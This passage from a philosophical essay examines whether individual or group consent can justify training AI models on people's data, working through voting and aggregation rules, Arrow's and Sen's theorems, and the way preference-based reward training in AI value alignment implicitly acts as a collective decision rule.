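It is even harder to say who is wronged by effects on culture. If many novelists relied on the same few models, new novels might become more alike, and readers who had never used a model would have less to choose from. The novelists' permission to train on their books wouldn't cover that loss, but it is difficult to name a reader whose rights it infringes.

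### The objection from ordinary competition

Many people lose out to competition or new technology without being asked. A baker loses customers to a better bakery, or a corner shop closes after a supermarket opens. The first spreadsheet programs took over work that people had done by hand. If everyone who stood to lose in such ways had a veto, hardly anyone could start a business or invent anything. So the harm a model does to people doesn't by itself show that the developer needed to ask them.

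This defeats the broadest version of the view, on which everyone whom training affects must agree to it. Viljoen doesn't hold that version. In another of her examples, Alice installs a video doorbell that shares its recordings with the police. Her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, both lose something from a purchase they had no part in, but Cara runs a greater risk that a recording will lead the police or a neighbour to use violence against her. Viljoen says that Beatrice's loss may be a mere inefficiency, while Cara's may reproduce racism. On her theory, data use is wrong when it creates or worsens unjust relations between people, such as exploitation or oppression, so a loss alone doesn't make it wrong.

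The illustrator could answer that her case is different because the supermarket didn't stock its shelves with the shopkeeper's own goods. That complaint is fair if the developer trained on her drawings without permission. But it is about the use of her drawings, and the developer can resolve it by leaving them out. An illustrator who refused, and whose drawings were left out, can't make the same complaint about the clients she loses to the model.

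She might also say that the scale is different. A shopkeeper who loses to a supermarket can look for similar work elsewhere, but if a model takes over most commercial illustration, there may be no similar work to find. That would be a strong reason for governments to provide retraining or income support, but it doesn't obviously mean that the developer needs her permission. If losing one client doesn't wrong her, it is hard to see how losing all of them would, unless the developer gained them by fraud or by abusing a monopoly.

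A more promising reply is that people accept losses from competition partly because there are rules against fraud, price-fixing and unsafe goods, and their legislature can change those rules. The corner shopkeeper can't veto the supermarket, but he can vote for planning laws that keep it out of the town centre. Similarly, the illustrator may be entitled, like everyone else, to a say in the rules for training models, even without a claim to be asked about any particular model.

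### Losses and wrongs

Imagining the same effect without any training data helps separate the cases. A teenager could reasonably complain if a shop assistant guessed that she was pregnant and told her father, and it makes no difference if software does the guessing. The man whose sister wrote about his illness could complain if she had told a reporter about it. The stranger with the tattoo could complain if an officer detained him on a hunch. Each of them has a claim to privacy or liberty that existed before anyone built a model. The illustrator who loses clients to a cheaper competitor has no such claim, and neither does the reader who is bored by new novels.

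The test leaves a gap, because most of these people have a claim against a particular use of a model, and the training itself might seem harmless. In a case Mühlhoff gives, psychiatric researchers ask patients for voice recordings and use them to train a model to detect depression. The patients consent, hoping to improve diagnosis. The trained model contains no data that identifies anyone, so the researchers can pass it to a firm that makes software for screening job applicants. The firm uses it on video interviews, and employers reject people who have depression or merely sound as if they do. None of the applicants need to have been in the study.

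Someone who thinks only uses can wrong people would regulate the hiring firm and not the researchers, but Mühlhoff thinks that comes too late. An applicant who refuses to let an employer analyse her interview probably won't get the job, so a right to refuse at that stage gives her little protection. He and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose purpose limitation for models. Developers would have to state a model's purpose before training it, and nobody could later use the model, or pass it on, for an incompatible purpose. This rule is sensible for a model that detects depression, but, like broad consent, it would offer much less protection with a general-purpose model.

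His proposal also shows that a developer can sometimes avoid wronging outsiders without getting their permission. Job applicants never consented to the depression model, but if it stays in the clinic, it doesn't infringe their claims, so they have nothing to waive. Similarly, the company with 1,000 users can't get permission from everyone whose health its model might reveal, but it can try to prevent those disclosures. The additive view could therefore accommodate some of these cases if it required developers to prevent such uses as well as ask for consent.

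That wouldn't help with Cate and her neighbours. They disagree about what the town should do with everyone's data, so whatever it decides, some of them will live under a plan they would have refused. A developer that releases a general-purpose model puts many people in their position. It has to choose, for instance, how readily the model will discuss suicide, and one setting may help some people and endanger others. Nobody has a right to the outcome they prefer, but it doesn't follow that the developer has the standing to choose for all of them.

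## How many consents make a group's consent

The company might say that it isn't choosing for its users, because it asked them and 700 of the 1,000 said yes, so its users as a group have agreed. People often talk about groups this way, as when they say a village agreed to a bypass that some villagers hate. To justify this claim, the company needs an aggregation rule and a reason why the rule should bind the 200 who refused.

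### Everyone or nobody

Under a unanimity rule, nobody is bound by a decision they didn't agree to. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed such a rule for taxation in 1896. He wanted taxpayers to have the same protection as shoppers, who never need to pay more for something than they think it is worth (Thomas, 2023, *Knut Wicksell*). Parliament would vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and everyone would have to agree.

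Wicksell argued that this rule wouldn't block useful projects. Suppose a footbridge costs $600 and is worth $500 to Ana, $300 to Ben and nothing to Carl. If each has to pay $200, Carl votes no. If Ana pays $360, Ben pays $240 and Carl pays nothing, all three can accept it. Some such split exists whenever a project is worth more than it costs, so Wicksell took a failure to agree as the only possible proof that the project wasn't worth it. He expected the state to do more under his rule, because people would stop fighting useful schemes once they knew that nobody could overcharge them.

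Unanimous consent is unlikely in a large group, even if almost everyone is willing. If each of 10,000 people would independently agree with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With 1,000 people it is 37%, but no real platform could count on 99.9% of its users to agree. *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (Kominers and Weyl, 2012) gives a similar example in which a buyer needs something from each of 100 sellers and makes offers so generous that each accepts with probability 0.95. The buyer still succeeds less than 1% of the time. Users of one platform influence one another, so their answers would probably cluster, which would make unanimity likelier than these figures suggest, though one stubborn person could still prevent it.

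People may also refuse for strategic reasons. If a project needs everyone's signature, each person can hold out for most of the gain. This matters less for training data than for land, because a developer can do without any particular user's posts and has no reason to pay much for them. But if the developer needed every user's permission to release the model, each user would have a veto worth as much as the model.

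Wicksell eventually settled for less than unanimity. Wagner's encyclopedia entry *Knut Wicksell* puts his revised threshold at three quarters or seven eighths, a compromise between protecting taxpayers and getting anything done.

### The price of agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this compromise into a theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows what the votes will be about. She faces two costs. One is the harm she expects from decisions that go against her, which falls as the rule requires more people to agree and reaches zero at unanimity. The other is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises as more people have to agree and shoots up near unanimity, when holding out begins to pay. She should pick the rule with the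 lowest total. With invented figures, her choice might look like this:

| Share that must agree | Harm from others' decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| 75% | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| 90% | $10 | $60 | $70 |
| 100% | $0 | $500 | $500 |

With these figures she would choose 75%, but other figures would give a different answer, and Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about a bare majority. They expect her to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away people's rights. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the book, mentions towns where 20% of the property owners in an area can block an exception to the zoning rules, so at least 80% have to accept it.

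*The Rule of Unanimity* acknowledges that an outvoted minority has not agreed to the result. It points out that the minority suffers an externality just as much as people who live beside a smoking factory, because it can neither prevent the decision nor claim compensation.

This theory does little to help the company, even though 70% is a respectable share, because Buchanan and Tullock assume that everyone agrees to the voting rule itself. Their theory therefore still requires unanimous consent, only at an earlier stage, and the 1,000 users never agreed to any rule. The theory also depends on people not knowing which side they will be on. A professional illustrator on the platform can guess how she will fare in most votes about AI, so she would have little reason to accept a rule under which hobbyists can outvote her.

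### Counting reasons as well as heads

Some policies have to cover everybody or nobody. A town can't fluoridate the water in only some kitchens. Philosophers who dislike paternalism, roughly restricting people for their own good against their will, have still defended fluoridation. Gerald Dworkin and, later, J. D. Trout argued that it isn't paternalistic if the town does it for the sake of the people who want it.

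Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, thinks this dismisses the objectors too quickly. The town's motive may be blameless, but some people still have to drink fluoride against their will. Grill therefore asks when we may treat a divided group as if it had consented, though he doesn't believe that groups literally consent to anything.

The simplest answer is the fraction rule, on which a group consents if a large enough share of its members do. Suppose most members never use some unhealthy product and agree to a ban only because they think it would be good for the few who enjoy it, but those few refuse. A large enough majority would meet any threshold short of unanimity. Yet its members would be restricting other people, which is what opponents of paternalism object to, rather than restricting themselves to shape their own lives.

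If only people who consent out of self-interest counted towards the threshold, adding supporters could end a group's consent, which can't be right. Grill shows this with a local ban on gambling and a threshold of 70%. The group has 24 members: 20 addicts who want the ban for their own sake, two people who hardly gamble and support it for the sake of others, and two keen gamblers who refuse. Twenty of 24 is 83%, so the group consents. If five more people move in who hardly gamble and support the ban for others' sake, the share falls to 20 of 29, or 69%, and the group no longer consents. If four keen gamblers who oppose the ban had moved in instead, the share would have been 20 of 28, or 71%, and the group would still have consented.

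Grill repairs the rule by comparing the self-interested consenters only with the people who refuse. The five well-wishers then leave the count at 20 against two, while the four gamblers change it to 20 against six. One could also ignore people who refuse for others' sake, or give altruists less weight.

None of these rules accounts for how much is at stake for each person. Grill imagines a Spartan barracks where 81% of the warriors mildly favor a ban on loitering in the courtyard, while the other 19% get through their training only because they can rest there together. In an Athenian barracks, 81% are desperate for a courtyard in which to talk, and 19% object on principle but would lose next to nothing. Any rule based on shares alone gives the same answer in both places. If one Athenian in fifty switched from support to opposition, an 80% rule would approve the Spartan ban and reject the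 Athenian courtyard.

Grill offers two ways to account for how much people stand to gain or lose. One ignores what share of the group agrees, so that a group consents if the benefits to those who agree out of self-interest exceed the losses to those who refuse out of self-interest. The other still counts people but gives more weight to those with more at stake. Both raise the question of whether to count net effects. Someone who refuses fluoride may still get better teeth from it, and someone who agrees to a cigarette tax may pay a lot and smoke as much as before. If we count everyone's net gains and losses, including altruists', it no longer matters who said yes, and the rule becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Grill leans towards net effects but leaves the matter open, even though it determines whether the rule is about consent at all.

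### Why this isn't a vote

Grill denies designing a voting system. A vote in a legitimate parliament may justify a restriction, but that is a separate and disputed claim, and a liberal can think that a properly elected parliament has passed an illiberal law. Consent is supposed to do more than a vote. If a patient agrees to an operation, the surgeon has nothing to excuse, but a vote by everyone on the ward wouldn't permit the surgeon to operate on a patient who refuses. Grill accepts that rules for combining consent may run into the voting paradoxes, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But a majority vote may make a government legitimate despite such a cycle, and Grill thinks group consent could likewise help to justify a policy.

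The comparison with medicine also raises doubts about group consent. If the ward can't consent for the patient, it isn't obvious why 81% of a barracks can consent for the rest. Grill assumes that some members can sometimes consent for the others and asks when. That is a reasonable assumption for a paper on aggregation rules, but the company has to justify it.

### Benefits that a refuser takes off the scales

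Even someone who grants the assumption may doubt that there is a right number of consents. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, writing about armed intervention to protect a persecuted group, says there is apparently "no principled way of determining how widespread consent must be". Parry quotes this in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017) and tries to supply a principle.

Parry begins with a pacifist alone in a lift, who refuses to let a rescuer shoot the attacker sawing through the cable. Parry thinks the rescuer should hold fire, because people have a power over how their own good is used. Just as I can stop you from using my car, I can stop you from using a benefit to me to justify what you do. If five people are in the lift and only one wants help, the rescuer may shoot, because saving that one person is reason enough to kill the attacker. The other four are saved too, but the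 justification doesn't depend on their good.

The share of people who consent matters when a rescue would harm innocent people. Suppose the rescuer has only a grenade, which will also kill a bystander, and that killing one bystander is justified only if it saves at least five others. If all five people in the lift consent to being rescued, the rescuer may throw the grenade. If one of them refuses, only four lives count in favour, and the rescuer may not throw it.

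The share needed therefore depends on the case. Take 50 people in a besieged building and the same ratio of five to one:

- If the rescue would kill one bystander, five of the 50 have to be willing, or 10%.
- If it would kill four, 20 have to be willing, or 40%.
- If it would kill ten, all 50 have to be willing, and a single refusal rules it out.

This partly answers Allen Buchanan. The threshold isn't arbitrary, because it follows from how much harm the rescue does and how much good may be counted in its favor. But it also depends on the ratio, and Parry offers five to one only as an illustration. Anyone who thinks no principled ratio exists would still find the threshold arbitrary.

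A more pressing objection is that the lone refuser in the lift seems to have a duty to agree, since four people will die if he doesn't. Parry replies that their claims have already been weighed against the bystander's and lost, so using them again to demand his agreement would count them twice. Similarly, a passer-by has no reason to step in front of a runaway trolley just to raise the number of people in danger to five. The reply is clever, but the four lost only because the fifth man withdrew his own claim to be saved, and whether he may do that is the point in dispute.

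Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, corrects Parry's theory in a way that matters for AI. Bowen argues that people who refuse a rescue may still be put at risk by it, so we can't treat them as though they didn't exist, as Parry says we can. Their refusal removes their benefit from the case for the rescue, but their right not to be put at risk still counts against it.

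### The rules on the platform

None of these writers discusses AI training, so applying their rules to the platform goes beyond their claims and requires some invented details. Suppose the company wants to train on all 1,000 users' posts. Of the 700 who agreed, 500 want to use the model and each value it at $10. The other 200 won't use it but think it would be good for everyone else. The 200 who refused all object because of how the training would affect them personally. For 180 of them, it would be a mild annoyance, equivalent to losing $5 each. The other 20 have posted about their illnesses and would each pay $2,000 to keep that out of a model. The threshold is 70% throughout.

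| Rule | Count | Does the platform consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 200 refusals | No |
| Fraction | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | Yes, just |
| Self-interested fraction | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | No |
| Self-interested consenters against refusers | 500 of 700 (71%) | Yes |
| Benefits against costs | $5,000 against $40,900 | No |
| Weighted head count, with the 20 counting five times | 500 of 780 (64%) | No |

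The same people give the same answers in every row, but the verdict changes four times. It also depends on whether the 100 users the company can't find are counted. The plain fraction is 70% with them and 78% (700 of 900) without them, and only the second figure meets Wicksell's lower threshold of three quarters. A company that could choose the rule after seeing the answers could get the result it wanted.

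Parry's principle applies to people outside the group, such as the man whose sister wrote about his illness. Suppose the model would be worth $10 to every user and would do $1,800 worth of harm to him and a few others like him, and that benefits must be at least five times the harm. If nobody had refused, the benefits would be $10,000, or 5.6 times the harm, and the company could go ahead. The 200 refusals reduce the benefits to at most $8,000, or 4.4 times the harm, so the company could not go ahead. On Bowen's version, any harm to the refusers makes the requirement even harder to meet. The dollar figures make the method look better than it is, though, because Parry weighs lives against lives, and it is doubtful that any number of people saving a few minutes each could justify exposing one man's medical history.

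Even if the benefits were large enough, neither the brother nor anyone acting for him would have consented. The users' agreement would only have supplied reasons for overriding his claim. Similarly, Grill's plain fraction rule is recognisably about consent but gives bad answers, and the versions that give better answers rely increasingly on weighing harms and benefits, which a company could do without asking anybody.

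### No fraction binds a refuser

On a strict libertarian view, as on the additive view, other people's signatures can't waive a refuser's right, whether there are 700 of them or 999. Norman Daniels, describing the libertarian position on workplace safety rules, writes that the minority's autonomy is "not a privilege so easily suspended at majority whim". Grill accepts that a libertarian can consistently say this, perhaps with an exception for catastrophes, but sees a serious drawback. People often want rules that bind them along with everyone else, and if one objector could always block such rules, the people who want them would lose an important way of shaping their own lives.

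That reply works for fluoride but not for posts, because the town has to treat everyone's water or no one's, while the company can train on the posts of the 700 and delete the rest. The people who want the model can have it, perhaps in a slightly worse form, without overriding anyone's refusal. So the libertarian seems to be right about the posts, and people who aren't libertarians can accept this too.

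The model's behaviour after release is more like the water supply, because the company can't give each affected person a model with different effects on the world. That makes the 1,000 users the wrong group to ask. *Collective consent in networks* (2021), a conference paper on social media, doubts that a platform's users could consent as a single agent, because their data reveals too much about people outside the platform. It concludes that the only suitable group would be democratic society as a whole. A society that size can't decide by collecting individual consents. It would need to make a joint decision through a vote, representatives or legislation, and the authority of that decision would have to come from something other than the consent of the losing side.

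## Whether many preferences can form one collective decision

Even a society-wide vote on AI training might not express anything the society wants. The political scientist William Riker defended a general version of this view in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He drew on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one. He argued that the same ballots can produce different winners under different reasonable rules, and that whoever controls the order of the votes can often control the outcome. If so, there may be no collective will for a vote to reveal.

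### A majority against every option

Suppose three users have to choose, for everyone on the platform, between no training, training for research use only and training for commercial use. Maya, a novelist, wants no training, but prefers research use to commercial use. Jonas, a biologist, wants research use, but prefers commercial use to no training. Petra, a photographer, wants commercial use because she hopes it will earn her licence fees. Her second choice is no training, since research use would expose her pictures and pay her nothing.

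| | Maya | Jonas | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | No training | Research use | Commercial use |
| Second choice | Research use | Commercial use | No training |
| Third choice | Commercial use | No training | Research use |

Maya and Petra prefer no training to research use. Maya and Jonas prefer research use to commercial use. Jonas and Petra prefer commercial use to no training. Whichever option the group adopts, two of the three prefer the same alternative, even though each person's own ranking is coherent. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

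If the company holds a vote between two options and then a second vote between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins. A company that wants commercial use can therefore get it by first asking its users to choose between no training and research use. No training wins that vote and then loses to commercial use, and the company can truthfully announce that its users chose commercial use by two to one.

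### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer rule can't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1951 for any choice between three or more options by two or more people. He considered rules that turn everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group, with no gaps and no cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives his other conditions, which in plain words are:

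- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any coherent rankings that people might have.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences always settle the group's ranking.

Each condition looks modest, but no rule meets them all. The usual response, according to Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, is to weaken independence, so that people's views of a third option can affect the group's choice between the other two. Many rules do this, and they often disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, which works as follows if the options are the three kinds of training:

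| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No training | Research use | Commercial use |
| 4 | No training | Commercial use | Research use |
| 9 | Research use | Commercial use | No training |
| 4 | Commercial use | No training | Research use |
| 2 | Commercial use | Research use | No training |

Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Commercial use wins with 25 points, ahead of research use with 24 and no training with 20. Under instant runoff, the option with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' votes go to their next choice. Commercial use drops out, and no training then beats research use by 12 to 11. Under ranked pairs, the group follows the majority on each pair of options but, where the majorities form a cycle, ignores the narrowest one, and research use wins. The same 23 honest ballots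 produce three different winners, and a company could defend any of them as the group's decision.

### Why a veto is different

Individual consent avoids part of this difficulty. On the additive view, the company needs only a yes or no from each person about their own material, such as their photographs. No one ranks options for the group, so the company has no rankings to combine.

The difficulty returns when the decision is about the model itself. A unanimity rule, which gives everyone a veto, meets the four conditions listed above but doesn't produce a full ranking. It leaves two options unranked whenever people disagree about their order, and Maya, Jonas and Petra disagree about every pair.

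When the rule produces no decision, whatever is already in place continues. If the company hasn't trained a model yet, Maya alone can block both kinds of training. But if it has already released a commercial model, Petra alone can keep it on the market, because she prefers it to both alternatives. The people, their wishes and the rule are the same in both cases. Vetoes therefore protect people who object to training only if the starting point is that no model has been trained, and a developer can shift that starting point in its own favour by training first and asking afterwards.

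### When everyone controls their own data

The economist Amartya Sen found in 1970 that individual control can also conflict with what everybody prefers. His liberal paradox, which starts from weaker conditions than Arrow's, shows that no rule for collective decisions can guarantee three things at once. The rule must work for any preferences, it must never choose an option if everyone prefers another available one, and it must give at least two people each the final say over some private matter of their own.

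Suppose a sister and brother, Nora and Felix, each kept a diary of their mother's last illness, and a developer wants one of the diaries to train a model that advises carers. Nora would prefer that the developer use neither. If it must use one, she would prefer her own, because she wrote discreetly while Felix wrote about the whole family. Felix wants the model to exist, so using neither diary is his last choice. His first choice is Nora's, because she is a nurse and he thinks her diary would help carers most, and his second is his own.

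Nora and Felix each control their own diary. Nora would rather the developer train on neither diary than on hers, so she withholds it. Felix would rather it train on his than on neither, so he hands his over. The developer therefore trains on Felix's diary, although both of them would have preferred it to train on Nora's instead.

Nozick replied to Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights fix certain facts rather than rank outcomes for a group. Any collective choice has to work within those facts, such as whether Nora's diary is available. On this view, people who exercise their rights sometimes end up with a result they both like less than an alternative, and nothing has gone wrong. This is a good defence of Nora's right to refuse, but it also means that a company can't infer from valid individual choices that people are content with the result.

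Nora and Felix could agree that she hands over her diary and he keeps his private. The agreement would have to be binding, because once Felix has withdrawn, Nora would do best to withdraw too. They can't make such a deal through ordinary consent forms, where each person answers only about their own data and can't answer "yes, if my brother says no".

### Two majorities for and one against

A group can also contradict itself when it votes on reasons. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, now called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a review panel may authorize training only if users validly gave their data and the purpose is acceptable.

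| | Data validly given? | Purpose acceptable? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can accept each of two conditions while a majority also denies that both hold. In a review of the field, List explains that majority voting can't guarantee consistent judgements when a decision is complex enough.

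The training goes ahead if the panel votes on each of the two conditions and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. Voting on the conditions gives the panel reasons it can publish and apply to the next case. But if training would wrong people whenever either condition fails, it is hard to justify going ahead when two of the three members think one or the other fails.

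Companies could use surveys to exploit the gap. If two thirds of users say they shared their data freely and two thirds approve of the purpose, as few as one third may hold both views.

### How value training combines preferences

Developers already combine people's preferences on a large scale, in value training. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the standard Bradley–Terry formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). This is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. The developer then trains the AI model to give answers that score well.

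The formula treats disagreement as random error around a shared scale. But raters may disagree because they have different incomes or values, which the reward model has no information about. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that in that case the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as a Borda count. The proof assumes that the data are unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the reward model can give any answer any score.

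Say three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, by three to two. The Borda points are:

- A: three first places, for 6 points.
- B: two first places and three second places, for 7 points.
- C: two second places, for 2 points.

So B wins by 7 points to 6. Fitting the Bradley–Terry scores to these preferences gives B a lead of about 0.3 over A, which predicts that raters will choose B over A about 58% of the time. They actually do so 40% of the time.

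B wins only because C is on the list. Without C, A would beat B by three to two. The developer decides which answers raters compare, so it can affect the result without changing anyone's mind or even intending to. Language models tend to produce many slightly different versions of the same answer. In their survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores of the others. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but somebody then has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

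Raters may also have a reason to lie. If two of the three who favour A falsely rank C above B, the totals become 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so A wins.

B may still be the better choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour answers with broad acceptability, which critics say rewards blandness. Whether B is a fair compromise depends partly on how much people have at stake, which the comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, American grants for students from poorer families. Training on their feedback leads the chatbot to mention the grants less. A poorer student may then miss the chance to go to college so that most users can save a few seconds.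 Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify the answer with the greatest average benefit from such comparisons alone.

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This produces the Copeland rule instead of a Borda count. The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so A would win the five-rater case. Replacing the split changes whose preference prevails, though an engineer might think of it as cleaning noisy data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every method of learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

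### Unanimous preferences that training can reverse

Since the rule depends on technical choices, researchers have asked what any acceptable rule should guarantee. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) adapts two requirements, or axioms, from social choice theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency applies when the majority's choices on all pairs fit together into one ranking that the reward model can represent. It requires the scores to match that ranking.

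They study reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. For these models, they prove that the standard training formula and many like it can violate both axioms. The trained model may score one answer higher even when everyone prefers the other, because one set of weights has to fit every comparison. This can't happen in the idealised case that Siththaranjan and colleagues consider, where each answer can have any score.

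*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can go wrong even with one rater. In an example with invented numbers, a model scores answers by weighting two features, detail and accuracy, and the rater cares ten times as much about accuracy. Answer X is one point more detailed than answer Y and equally accurate. Answer Z is a hundredth of a point less detailed than Y and a hundredth of a point more accurate. The rater ranks X first, Z second and Y third. If the size of the weights is limited, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, because X's large lead in detail explains two of the three comparisons. The model then scores Y above Z, even though the only rater it learned from prefers Z. With several raters, disagreement can act like such a limit, because large weights incur heavy penalties wherever people disagree.

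Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, and for each place it considers the answers that the reward model can put there and chooses the one with the most majority victories. It never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The results show that violations of the axioms are possible, not that they are common in products.

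Work from late 2026 suggests the problem is hard to solve technically. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including simple neural networks. They show that it holds for weighted sums if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and differ by equal amounts, but majority consistency can fail even then. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, let each answer's score depart a little from the weighted sum and calculate the smallest total departure that satisfies the axioms. These corrections don't help with answers nobody has rated, so Nasipuri and colleagues also developed a method that improves the weighted sum itself. On one set of real preferences, it reduced axiom violations by 16.12% compared with the standard method.

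Thousands of raters rarely agree perfectly, but Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when a developer trains on a few written principles and treats each principle as a voter. An answer could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

### Random raters and limits on harm

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that training a model on pooled feedback has the same average effect on each person's welfare as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. This result assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of features and that raters see the same mix of questions as later users.

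This makes recruitment a decision about voting power. If 80% of the ratings come from one country, that country gets 80% of the draws, even if the developer only meant to find affordable workers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that, if raters make no random errors, none of them can gain by misreporting their preferences. This result differs from the five-rater case because it rests on different assumptions. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the AI varies its answers in proportion to the raters' choices, while Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that training optimizes for the highest-scoring answer. Real training is somewhere in between, since it pushes a model towards high-scoring answers but also keeps it close to where it started.

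Instead of simply pooling preferences, a developer could maximise total welfare on the condition that nobody's welfare falls below some floor. In practice this gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the idea on preferences they estimated from 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. Under pooled feedback, some people did worse than if the model had picked answers at random. A floor prevented losses beyond the chosen level, but raising the floor lowered average welfare. People with a great deal to lose, like the students who need grants, might be better off under such a rule, but the developer would need to know who they are and how much they stand to lose. Simple comparisons don't provide that information.

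### Replies to the sceptic

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but people's actual rankings may be more orderly. Suppose the options lie on a line from no training, through research use, to commercial use, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then produces no cycles, at least with an odd number of voters. In the original example, Petra doesn't fit this pattern, because she ranks both ends of the line above the middle. If she preferred research use to no training, research use would beat both other options. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that in a Condorcet cycle, someone will rank both ends above the middle however the options are lined up.

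How well this reply works depends on the question. People may well agree that the answers to "how much training?" fall along a line, although Petra's reason for disagreeing is sensible. They are much less likely to agree on how to order a chatbot's answers, because those differ in candour, caution, warmth and length all at once.

Discussion might help. If Petra learned that researchers would pay for her pictures and delete them afterwards, she might move research use up to second place, and the cycle would disappear without anyone changing their first choice. Participants only need to see the choice in similar terms for this to work, not reach agreement. But discussion can raise new considerations that make the disagreement more complicated, and it does nothing for people who didn't take part.

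Another reply is to accept that the group is divided and draw lots. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which set the odds so that no alternative would be more popular on average than the option drawn. For Maya, Jonas and Petra, each option would have a one in three chance. Drawing lots suits a chatbot, which answers similar questions millions of times and can give different answers. It is less attractive for deciding whether to release a model, because the company makes that decision once and may be unable to undo it.

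Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a rule openly. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. People outside the company could then examine the rule and object to it. Its designers would also have to decide which axioms matter for the task. If they worry about exaggeration, for instance, they could use the median rating instead of the average. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. The first rater can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by claiming it deserves 0, but the median stays at 6.

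A developer should at least commit to a rule before it sees the ballots, though openness doesn't settle which rule to choose. It should also check the results, because Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) prove in *Axiomatic Choice* that a rule derived from requirements on both the procedure and the outcome can produce decisions that violate those requirements.

### Consistency and authority

A developer who found a rule with every property these researchers want would have a coherent way of combining preferences, but not necessarily the standing to impose the result. A stranger could collect everyone's views on what to name a town's streets, combine them by a flawless rule and publish the list, but nobody in the town would have to use the names. Raters are in a similar position, since they agreed to compare answers for pay, and the people the model affects never chose them as representatives. Wojtowicz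 and colleagues acknowledge this gap when they call the choice of who sets the weights "a governance question that we do not address".

Authority doesn't require perfect consistency either. Elected governments can be legitimate despite cycles, since the losers had an equal vote and can try again later. Riker himself thought that elections don't reveal a popular will but are worth having because voters can use them to remove officials. The platform's 1,000 users can't remove its directors.

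The paradoxes still matter for theories that base legitimacy on fair procedures. Kugelberg (2022), in *Social choice problems with public reason proceduralism*, argues that the paradoxes threaten the view that a law can be legitimate because citizens have good public reasons to accept the procedure behind it, though he thinks political liberals can respond. The company's two-stage vote illustrates the problem. Every ballot was equal and the count was honest, but the company determined the winner by choosing the order of the votes. That vote gives Maya little reason to accept commercial use. She would have more reason if someone answerable to the users had chosen the options and the order.

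## Data trusts, data unions and collective licences

The company's users could appoint a representative to deal with it for them. Each user would give a single permission, and the representative would then decide which kinds of training to accept, at what price and on what conditions. This is consent to authority, since the users would be agreeing to terms that nobody has written yet. Unlike under the fraction rules, a member who dislikes a particular deal would still have agreed, by joining, to the way the representative makes deals.

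### Rights held in trust

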